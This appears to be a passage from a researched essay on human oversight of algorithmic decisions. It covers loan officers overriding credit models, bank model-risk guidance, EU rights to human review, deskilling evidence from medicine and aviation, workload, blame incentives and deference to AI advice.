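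A loan officer could not have seen this in any one file, because a woman paying 15% looks like any other borrower paying 15%. Suppose that among borrowers charged the same interest rate, 8% of women and 10% of men default. An officer would need the outcomes of about 3,200 loans to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At 800 loans a year, half of them to women, that would take eight years, and the officer would have to learn how every loan ended.

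A model reviewer with the lender's full records could find the gap in an afternoon, but would need some legal knowledge to choose a remedy. US lenders generally may not use sex or race to set a borrower's terms, so the reviewer can't fix the gap by adding them to the score. The reviewer also can't see what an officer learns by talking to an applicant, for example that a worrying rise in debt paid for a renovation that is now finished.

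### Effective challenge

US bank supervisors have had a standard for model reviewers since the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. On 17 April 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the principle but changes much of the surrounding guidance.

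| | 2011 guidance | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence |
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and risk warrant |
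| Overrides by users | Banks should examine the reasons and track the results | Not mentioned |

The older wording is more useful to someone choosing a reviewer because it describes what each condition looks like in practice. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) has the full text, adapted for the banks the agency supervises. Reviewers need technical skill and must also know the line of business that uses the model. They need explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to more senior people. A bank can show that reviewers have influence by pointing to cases in which it changed a model because of their work, which is hard to do with paperwork alone.

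"Incentives" also covered more than "independence" does. A reviewer who reports to a different manager from the developers is independent, but may still earn a bonus for approving models on time. Under the 2011 text, the bank was supposed to tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. SR 26-2 mentions misaligned incentives only briefly, in a passage on roles and responsibilities.

The 2011 text also explains why a bank can't leave this job to its loan officers. People who use a model are less likely to object to errors that benefit them, and they focus on whatever affects their own results. An officer with a target number of loans to approve has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many.

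Model reviewers can use loan officers' overrides to find a model's faults. Under the older guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant that the model needed revising. Banks can still use overrides this way, but the regulators no longer recommend it.

The regulators state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide how to control them. The guidance therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision.

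Other documents partly fill these gaps. A framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It has sections on keeping a human in the loop and on independent challenge. The consultancy CRA (2026) reports that the regulators also plan to seek public input on generative and agentic AI. Smaller banks answer largely to state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026.

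### Licences for loan officers

The rules for loan officers are more specific about training but have little to do with models. The SAFE Act, a US law passed in 2008, requires people who arrange home loans for non-bank lenders to have a state licence. To get one, they must take at least 20 hours of classes, including three on federal law and three on ethics, and score at least 75% on a written test. They must then take eight hours of classes a year. Bank employees who do the same work only have to register.

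The US licence is for people who take applications and offer or negotiate terms. An employee who decides whether to approve the loan but never deals with the borrower may not need one, so the person who can override the model may never have been tested.

The European Union's 2014 mortgage directive sets minimum knowledge requirements for lenders' staff in areas that include credit products, consumer law, property valuation, ethics and assessing whether a borrower can repay. Each country decides how much knowledge is enough and how staff must prove it, but since March 2019 experience alone has not been sufficient.

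Neither set of rules requires anyone to show that they can judge a model's output. The European requirement on assessing borrowers comes closest, because an officer who can assess a borrower unaided has an independent basis for disagreeing with a model. But officers can meet it without knowing which applicants the model tends to misjudge, or how often their own overrides turn out well. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, its competence requirement will also cover systems that score people's creditworthiness.

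### The right to a human decision

European law also gives some borrowers a right to a human reviewer. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor credit score asked SCHUFA, the German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA refused to give details and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A lender can therefore no longer assume that having an employee sign the refusal avoids the rules on automated decisions.

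The ruling does not state how much an officer must contribute, and this is hard to judge from the final decision alone. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) studied commercial loans rated first by a scorecard and then by a bank manager, whose rating was final. An algorithm could predict the managers' ratings with more than 95% accuracy. The managers may have added little, or they may have added sound judgment consistently. To find out which, the bank would have to compare both sets of ratings with how the loans performed.

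The EU's consumer credit directive, adopted in October 2023, lets consumers demand human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. The lender must explain the assessment, hear the consumer's side, and review the decision if asked. National rules implementing the directive are due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive also requires staff to have appropriate knowledge and competence, but it does not require a test of whether reviewers can recognise a wrong score.

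Most people who ask for a review will be applicants the lender turned down. The reviewer will see many wrong refusals and hardly any wrong approvals, so a good record in this job would not show that the reviewer could stop a bad loan.

### What officers know that the model does not

Officers can improve on a model when they learn something that the model has no information about. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested this with 428 suppliers that gave trade credit, which means delivering goods and letting the customer pay later. A company called Credit2B used a neural network to recommend a credit limit for each customer. From 30 November 2018, about half the suppliers, chosen at random, also had a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The instructions told them to use it for their "expertise and private information".

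Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the others. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For companies listed on a stock exchange or active on social media, the slider made no measurable difference, probably because the model already had much of the useful information.

The experiment measured the effect of giving people more discretion rather than comparing people with a machine, because some suppliers in the control group could already depart from the recommendation within limits. Two months is also a short time to judge a lender. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, though they chose the groups based on earlier theory. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

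*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided every application alone. The company then brought back loan officers, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped it from charging risky borrowers more to cover expected losses. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer then decides and must write down the reasons.

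Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. They measured the officer's contribution to each loan as what the loan earned minus an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. Officers contributed more when their notes recorded facts that are hard to put into a database. Their contribution was higher by about 0.46% of the amount lent when they noted that the borrower's family would help to repay, and by 0.44% when they had found an explanation for a lawsuit or an odd cash flow.

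A third study suggests that people can help even without new facts. LendingClub, a US online lending platform, randomly picked some borrowers for verification by a person after its algorithm had priced their loans. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compares verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using data from 2007 to 2020. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest, and the increases helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted.

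Higher interest can itself cause defaults by making payments harder to meet. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from the borrowers' existing risk, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly identified borrowers who were already riskier. They argue that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. But verification usually involves checking documents, so the reviewers may instead have learned things that the recorded profile did not contain. That would fit better with the trial of US loan specialists, whose judgments added nothing to the model's estimate when they saw only facts the model already had.

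Woo and colleagues also think some of the increases were simply cautious. A reviewer who adds a little to everyone's rate protects the lender without telling good borrowers from bad ones.

### When discretion costs money

The same freedom can make decisions worse. In the trade credit experiment, suppliers with the slider had more late payments than the control group when many other suppliers were competing for the same customers. Their total orders also grew by 68% more, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. If so, a test that counted only unpaid bills would have marked a business decision as an error of judgment.

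At the Chinese lender, officers increased profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, but they reduced it on about 43% of loans. The table shows how their contribution differed between loans with and without each feature.

| Feature of the loan or the officer's situation | Difference in contribution, as a share of the amount lent |
|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | +0.37 points |
| Existing client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | +0.22 points |
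| Borrower came from the officer's home province | −1.00 points |
| Officer was behind on approvals that day | −0.70 points |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 points |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 points |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 points |

The company assigned applications at random, so officers could not have chosen to handle borrowers from their home areas. The large loss on those loans therefore suggests favouritism. A conflict-of-interest rule would deal with this better than a course on AI.

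Chen and colleagues interpret the losses on borrowers with several loans as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is better. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". But these borrowers are also harder to assess, so officers could do badly on them without trusting the AI any less.

In July 2024, the company began to give equal weight to how many loans officers approved and how many of those loans defaulted, having not formally counted defaults before. Afterwards, officers' knowledge of business prospects and family support added more value, and the loss on borrowers from home shrank. But officers also lost more by departing from the AI on borrowers with several loans, and the effect of fatigue became clearer. The company changed the policy for everyone at once, so something else may have caused these differences.

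An organisation that wants officers to override the model more selectively may do better to show them the model's reasons, as doing so made overrides more selective in the field experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### Did the officers really beat the AI?

The average gain of 0.21% is weak evidence that the officers were better than the AI, because it depends on how Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit. In an example they give, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the loan earned 5,933 yuan. The researchers assumed that under the AI's limit the borrower would have drawn half as much and the loan would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer therefore gets credit for an extra 2,442 yuan.

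But the AI's terms would have earned about 7.0% of the amount lent, compared with 5.9% on the officer's terms. If the company could have lent the other 50,000 yuan to someone else on similar terms, it would have earned more by following the AI. Officers generally approved larger loans at lower rates, and their measured contribution came mainly from the difference in loan size.

Lending more was also unusually safe for this company. It almost always recovers the money it lends, partly because it pursues borrowers hard and may contact their relatives or business partners. A lender with more bad debts might lose money by lending as generously.

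The comparisons between kinds of loan are more trustworthy than the average because most errors in the estimate should affect both sides of a comparison. The results weakened when the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under either limit, up to the AI's limit, but all three signs of conflicting incentives were still associated with lower profit.

### Rejected applicants

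A lender can learn whether a borrower repaid, but not whether a rejected applicant would have. Privacy law prevented the Chinese company from keeping records of the people it rejected. In about 61% of the loans studied, the officer had approved someone the AI would have rejected, so the researchers could follow what happened. They could not see cases where an officer rejected someone the AI had approved. The company told them such overrides were rare, but these are the ones that would show an officer catching a bad loan.

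The missing outcomes can badly distort an officer's score. Suppose a model recommends approving 800 of 1,000 applicants, and an officer overrides it 80 times. In this example, a default costs the lender five times the profit on a repaid loan. The table lists gains in units of that profit.

| Override | Number | Would repay | Would default | Gain over the model | Can the lender see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
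| Approves someone the model would reject | 40 | 36 | 4 | +16 | Yes |
| Rejects someone the model would approve | 40 | 37 | 3 | −22 | No |

Only 39 of the officer's 80 overrides were right, and together the 80 cost the lender six units. On the visible record, however, 90% of the overrides appeared right and the officer appeared to have made the lender money.

Judging officers by their default rate does not solve this. If 5% of the applicants the model approves would default, an officer can lower the rate by rejecting any group with a higher risk. But at these costs a loan is worth making until the risk reaches one in six, or about 17%. An officer who rejects applicants with a 10% risk will have a better default rate but will lose the lender money and deny loans to creditworthy people.

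The bias also affects model reviewers. If they follow the 2011 advice to track the results of overrides, they will see the approvals that went wrong but none of the mistaken refusals. They might then conclude that the model is too lenient, but with a stricter model, even more mistakes would go unseen.

A lender can recover some of the missing information in three ways, all of which are imperfect.

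- **Approve a few rejected applicants at random.** This gives the most direct answer, but it costs money. If 30 of 100 such borrowers defaulted, the experiment would cost the profit on 80 good loans.
- **Compare strict and lenient officers.** This works if the lender assigns applications at random. Suppose one officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and has 40 defaults, while another approves 900 and has 55. The extra 100 borrowers produced 15 defaults, which is just inside the one-in-six limit, so the strict officer is probably rejecting too many. The comparison assumes that both officers rank applicants in much the same way.
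- **Follow rejected applicants who borrow elsewhere.** Credit bureaus may have records of whether they repaid, if the law allows the lender to use them. But people who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not.

Reviews under the new European directive will also provide some evidence, since a lender can see whether the people it approved after a complaint repay their loans. Applicants who complain may differ from those who give up, so their repayment rate may not hold for everyone the lender turned down.

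### What each overseer's test should include

A test for loan officers should focus on the interview, where officers seem to add the most. An examiner can pair closed applications with recorded or acted conversations. In some conversations, the applicant mentions a fact that the model did not have and that should change the decision, while in others the applicant is just likeable or comes from the officer's home town. The officer decides each application and, when overriding the model, names the fact that justifies it. This would distinguish officers who learn something from the conversation from those who only become more confident.

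The examiner should score wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately and weight each by its cost. Closed files with known outcomes come almost entirely from people the lender approved, so the test will provide little evidence of how well someone judges the kinds of applicants the lender has always turned away. Any loans the lender made at random would be especially valuable because they can include such applicants.

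A model reviewer should be tested on a whole model. An employer can take a retired scoring model and plant faults in it, such as a variable that nobody could know at the time of application, or a default rate that is too low for one group of borrowers. The reviewer gets the data and documents that would be available at work, which may not include the code or training data if the model comes from an outside supplier. The examiner counts the faults the reviewer finds and the sound features the reviewer mistakes for faults.

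Tests of this kind cannot measure influence. To measure it, the bank can list the serious faults its reviewers reported over the past two years and check how many it corrected before the model caused losses.

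## Keeping skill, time and authority on the job

An overseer who was competent when appointed can become ineffective without anyone noticing. They may lose skill because the model now does the work they used to practise on. Their employer may give them more cases than they can check, or they may learn that overriding the model gets them into trouble. An overseer who has 15 seconds for each case needs more time rather than more training, and neither will help if they are afraid to object.

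### Does using a model erode skill?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor, the endoscopist, uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible adenomas on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

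The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something other than the software may explain the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. But those figures leave out screening colonoscopies, so the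 total workload probably rose by less.

Detection was also lower with the software switched on, which is another reason for doubt. In the second period, endoscopists using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before anyone had it, though this difference could be chance. In randomised trials, such software has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. We would expect lower rates both with and without it if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Endoscopists also found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

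Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A hospital could test this by having endoscopists examine recordings without the software and with plenty of time.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed similar software in half its rooms. Detection did not fall in the rooms without the software. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in those rooms as in the rooms with the software. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients in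 the two sets of rooms may also have differed. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a newer prospective trial by Pedersen and colleagues (*Endoscopy*, 2026), which a hospital should consult before it sets a policy.

In both the Polish and the Japanese study, endoscopists performed about half of the colonoscopies without AI, so neither study shows what happens to someone who uses it for every case.

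### Thinking skills and handling skills

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on deskilling, calls aviation the best-established model for it but says it is still contested whether AI causes deskilling.

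If the same pattern holds elsewhere, overseers are at particular risk, because their job consists mostly of the skills that faded in pilots. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes radiotherapy staff who used AI to plan treatments and became worse at planning by hand and at checking plans. The evidence is staff accounts and an informal exercise, so it does not show how much skill they lost.

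Randomised experiments have tested shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review, warns that a drop immediately after researchers remove the AI may reflect low motivation or the change in conditions rather than lost skill. It also describes customer-support agents who kept part of their gains when their AI system was down.

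Overseers may lose skill without decisions getting worse overall. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people get less practice. But better AI also makes fewer errors. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and its overseer catches half of its errors. In 1,000 cases, 25 errors remain. If a new version is 99% accurate and the overseer's catch rate falls to 20%, only eight remain. The organisation is better off unless those eight include the serious errors it appointed the overseer to stop.

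### What practice without the model costs

The usual remedy for skill loss is scheduled work without the model. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend this for endoscopists, either in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. No study has shown how much of this practice is enough. If the Polish endoscopists lost skill, they lost it while doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so switching the model off now and then may not be enough.

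Practice also takes time. If an overseer handles 200 cases a day with the model and 84 without it, working one day in ten without the model would reduce the ten-day total from 2,000 cases to 1,884, a drop of about 6%.

People whose cases fall on days without the model may be worse off. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If that held elsewhere, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 100 patients they examined without AI. Practicing on closed cases avoids this problem. Overseers also get practice when they form their own view of a case before seeing the model's recommendation, and nobody loses the benefit of the model.

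Not every skill is worth maintaining. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over time, surgeons became able to handle many of those complications without opening it. An organisation can let a skill lapse if someone can still catch and correct the model's errors without it. But a radiologist who checks for cancers a model has missed must still be able to find cancers unaided.

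### How beginners become experts

Experienced overseers learned their subject before the model was introduced, but new ones may never get the chance. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes how a beginner has good reason to follow advice that is usually right in each case, but one who follows it every time misses the practice that builds expertise.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Half of the engineers had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The engineers with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need.

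*When AI performs, what remains?* describes a similar result among almost 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use a GPT-4 tutor freely got 48% higher grades on practice work than other students, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A supervisor who judged trainees by their assisted work would have thought they were learning faster.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. The paper suggests that software could ask users for a first attempt, delay its help or offer only a hint, but the experiment did not test these remedies.

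An employer could have each beginner decide 500 closed cases unaided, with feedback, before they see the model's recommendations. At five minutes a case, this would take about 42 hours, plus the supervisor's time. The practice produces nothing the employer can use, unlike the necessary work beginners used to learn from, and the trained person may leave for a competitor. So employers may provide too little of it unless a regulator or professional body requires it, as US rules require new mammogram readers to read 240 examinations under supervision.

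### Time for a real check

A reviewer who receives 200 recommendations in a seven-hour day has 2.1 minutes for each, without breaks. The time needed depends on the work. The British screening readers in Taib's study took about half a minute to read a set of mammograms, while loan officers at the Chinese lender spent about half an hour talking to each applicant. An organisation can find out how much time its own cases need by timing competent people who have no queue.

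Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, a 20-second glance catches 20%, and ten of the 200 recommendations are wrong. One reviewer can glance at all 200 and still have time to check 70 properly.

| How the cases are reviewed | Reviewers needed | Errors caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at every case | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Glance at every case, and check 70 random ones properly | 1 | 4.1 |
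| Glance at every case, and check the 70 most doubtful properly | 1 | 6.2 |
| Check every case properly | 2.4 | 8.0 |

The third row assumes that the 70 most doubtful cases contain seven of the ten errors. An organisation that cannot afford 2.4 reviewers would do much better to have its one reviewer check selected cases properly than look at every case a little faster. It should also state openly that the other 130 cases get only a glance, so that nobody takes the reviewer's signature as proof of a full check.

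Without such a plan, reviewers have to choose for themselves which outputs to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline grades or for the AI's known weaknesses. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though most of the errors were probably elsewhere.

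### The Polish unemployment offices

In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on personal details and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile were eligible for very little. Job centre clerks could change the profile the computer gave, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

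An accurate system would need few changes, so the low figure does not prove that the clerks failed. The reasons for it are more worrying, because none of them concerns whether the profile was right. The clerks were formally allowed to override the system but lacked the time or support to do so.

### Blame, liability and targets

An overseer who expects more blame for one kind of mistake than for the other has a reason to avoid it, whatever the evidence in the case. Suppose an overseer thinks a yes-or-no recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong. If they care only about avoiding blame, they will override it when:

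*p* > blame for a wrong override / (blame for a wrong override + blame for a wrong acceptance)

If a wrong override brings five times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, the overseer will accept the recommendation unless they are at least 83% sure it is wrong. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks doctors may feel this pressure because agreeing with an AI can seem less risky than defending an override.

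If the blame is reversed, so that overseers are blamed more for accepting a wrong recommendation than for overriding a right one, they will override whenever they are more than 17% sure the recommendation is wrong. A doctor who could be sued for a missed cancer, but not for an unnecessary biopsy, has this incentive to override a model that finds nothing. Such defensive overrides can look like vigilance in the records.

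Some errors are much worse than others, so a low or high threshold can be appropriate. It becomes a problem when the blame for an error does not match the harm. Targets can have the same effect as blame. Officers at the Chinese lender, for example, made less profitable decisions on days when they were behind on approvals.

Rewarding accuracy helps, but it may not restore the judgment people would have used alone. In one experiment described in *The Capability Transfer*, participants could decline to answer. They did so 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Rewards for accuracy made participants with AI advice decline more often and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than those without AI. The researchers chose questions on which the advice was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a reliable model.

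An organisation can reduce the pressure to agree with the model by making acceptance and override equally easy to record. If it requires a written reason for each override, it could also require one for a random sample of acceptances. A quota for overrides would be a mistake, because overseers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

### Blame for failures nobody could prevent

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automation often take the blame for failures they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, whose pilots had never practised for the failure they faced.

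Overseers may still be at fault. To find out whether an overseer was careless or the job was impossible, an organisation can give the missed case to several comparable colleagues, mixed in with other cases and under the same time limit. If most of them also miss it, disciplining the first overseer will not prevent the next error, and the organisation would do better to change the caseload, the display or the model.

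### When people know the answer and still defer

Overseers may let an error stand even if they have time and nobody will punish them for objecting. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a preregistered experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of five out of ten for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark, which was eight in one version of the exercise and two in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the mark of five.

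When the initial mark was too low, teachers' final marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given the initial mark, and 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the initial mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

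The effect is small, at 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and teachers left much of the error uncorrected whichever label they saw. But its direction matters, because a human check is supposed to protect students who get unfairly low marks. The deference also seemed strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Employers should not assume that their keenest users of AI will be their best overseers.

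It is less clear why teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice.

### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that such requirements can do harm. The argument has five steps:

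1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects the public only if people can catch the algorithm's errors and correct its biases.
3. Experiments show that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore provides much less protection than it promises.
5. The promise nevertheless reassures the public and moves responsibility from agencies and suppliers to front-line staff, so it lends legitimacy to tools that should not be in use.

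The third step is the one that better oversight could rebut. Much of the evidence supports that step, but many experiments tested amateurs who had no practice or feedback. People have also improved on a model when they had information it lacked, as some suppliers did when they set credit limits for private companies. If an agency gives its overseers time and authority, then plants errors to test them and shows that they catch most of the mistakes that matter, step four does not follow for that agency.

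Green's proposal is compatible with this reply. It would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting the tool, and it would let the public review the decision. The disagreement is then about what agencies will do in practice. A test protects the public only if an agency whose overseers fail it stops using the tool or fixes the problem. An agency that has already paid for the tool has a reason to choose an easy test.

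Good test results also don't show that a tool should exist. Even if Polish clerks had corrected every wrong profile, they would still have been rationing help by profile, which critics of the system also opposed. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against it.

### Signs to watch in the logs

Most review software can record how long a case was open, which evidence the overseer opened, and what they decided. If it also records the overseer's own view before showing the recommendation, the logs can help distinguish fading skill from a lack of time or authority.

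| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| First answers become less accurate over several months | Fading skill | Results on closed cases without the model and without time pressure |
| First answers stay accurate, but the overseer more often abandons right ones | Low confidence, or pressure to agree | Private interviews, and what happened after recent overrides |
| Overrides fall late in the day or when the queue is long | Lack of time | The same overseer's results with fewer cases |
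| Many acceptances take less time than it takes to read the file | Lack of time or attention | Whether the overseer opened the evidence |
| The overseer catches seeded errors, but managers reverse most real overrides | Lack of authority | An independent review of the reversed cases |
| Nearly all overrides go in the direction that is safer for the overseer | Fear of liability | How many of those overrides were right |
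| Approvals jump just before a deadline | A performance target | Outcomes of those approvals |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, overrides should fall when a model improves, so the organisation needs to compare the override rate with the model's error rate from independent audits.

Chance also produces false alarms. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 recommendations a week and normally overrides 2% of them, or 20. Even if nothing changes, overrides will drop to ten or fewer in about one week in 100. A manager with ten overseers would see this about five times a year. One low week is a good reason to re-examine some of that overseer's accepted cases. Two low weeks in a row for the same overseer would happen by chance less than once in ten years.
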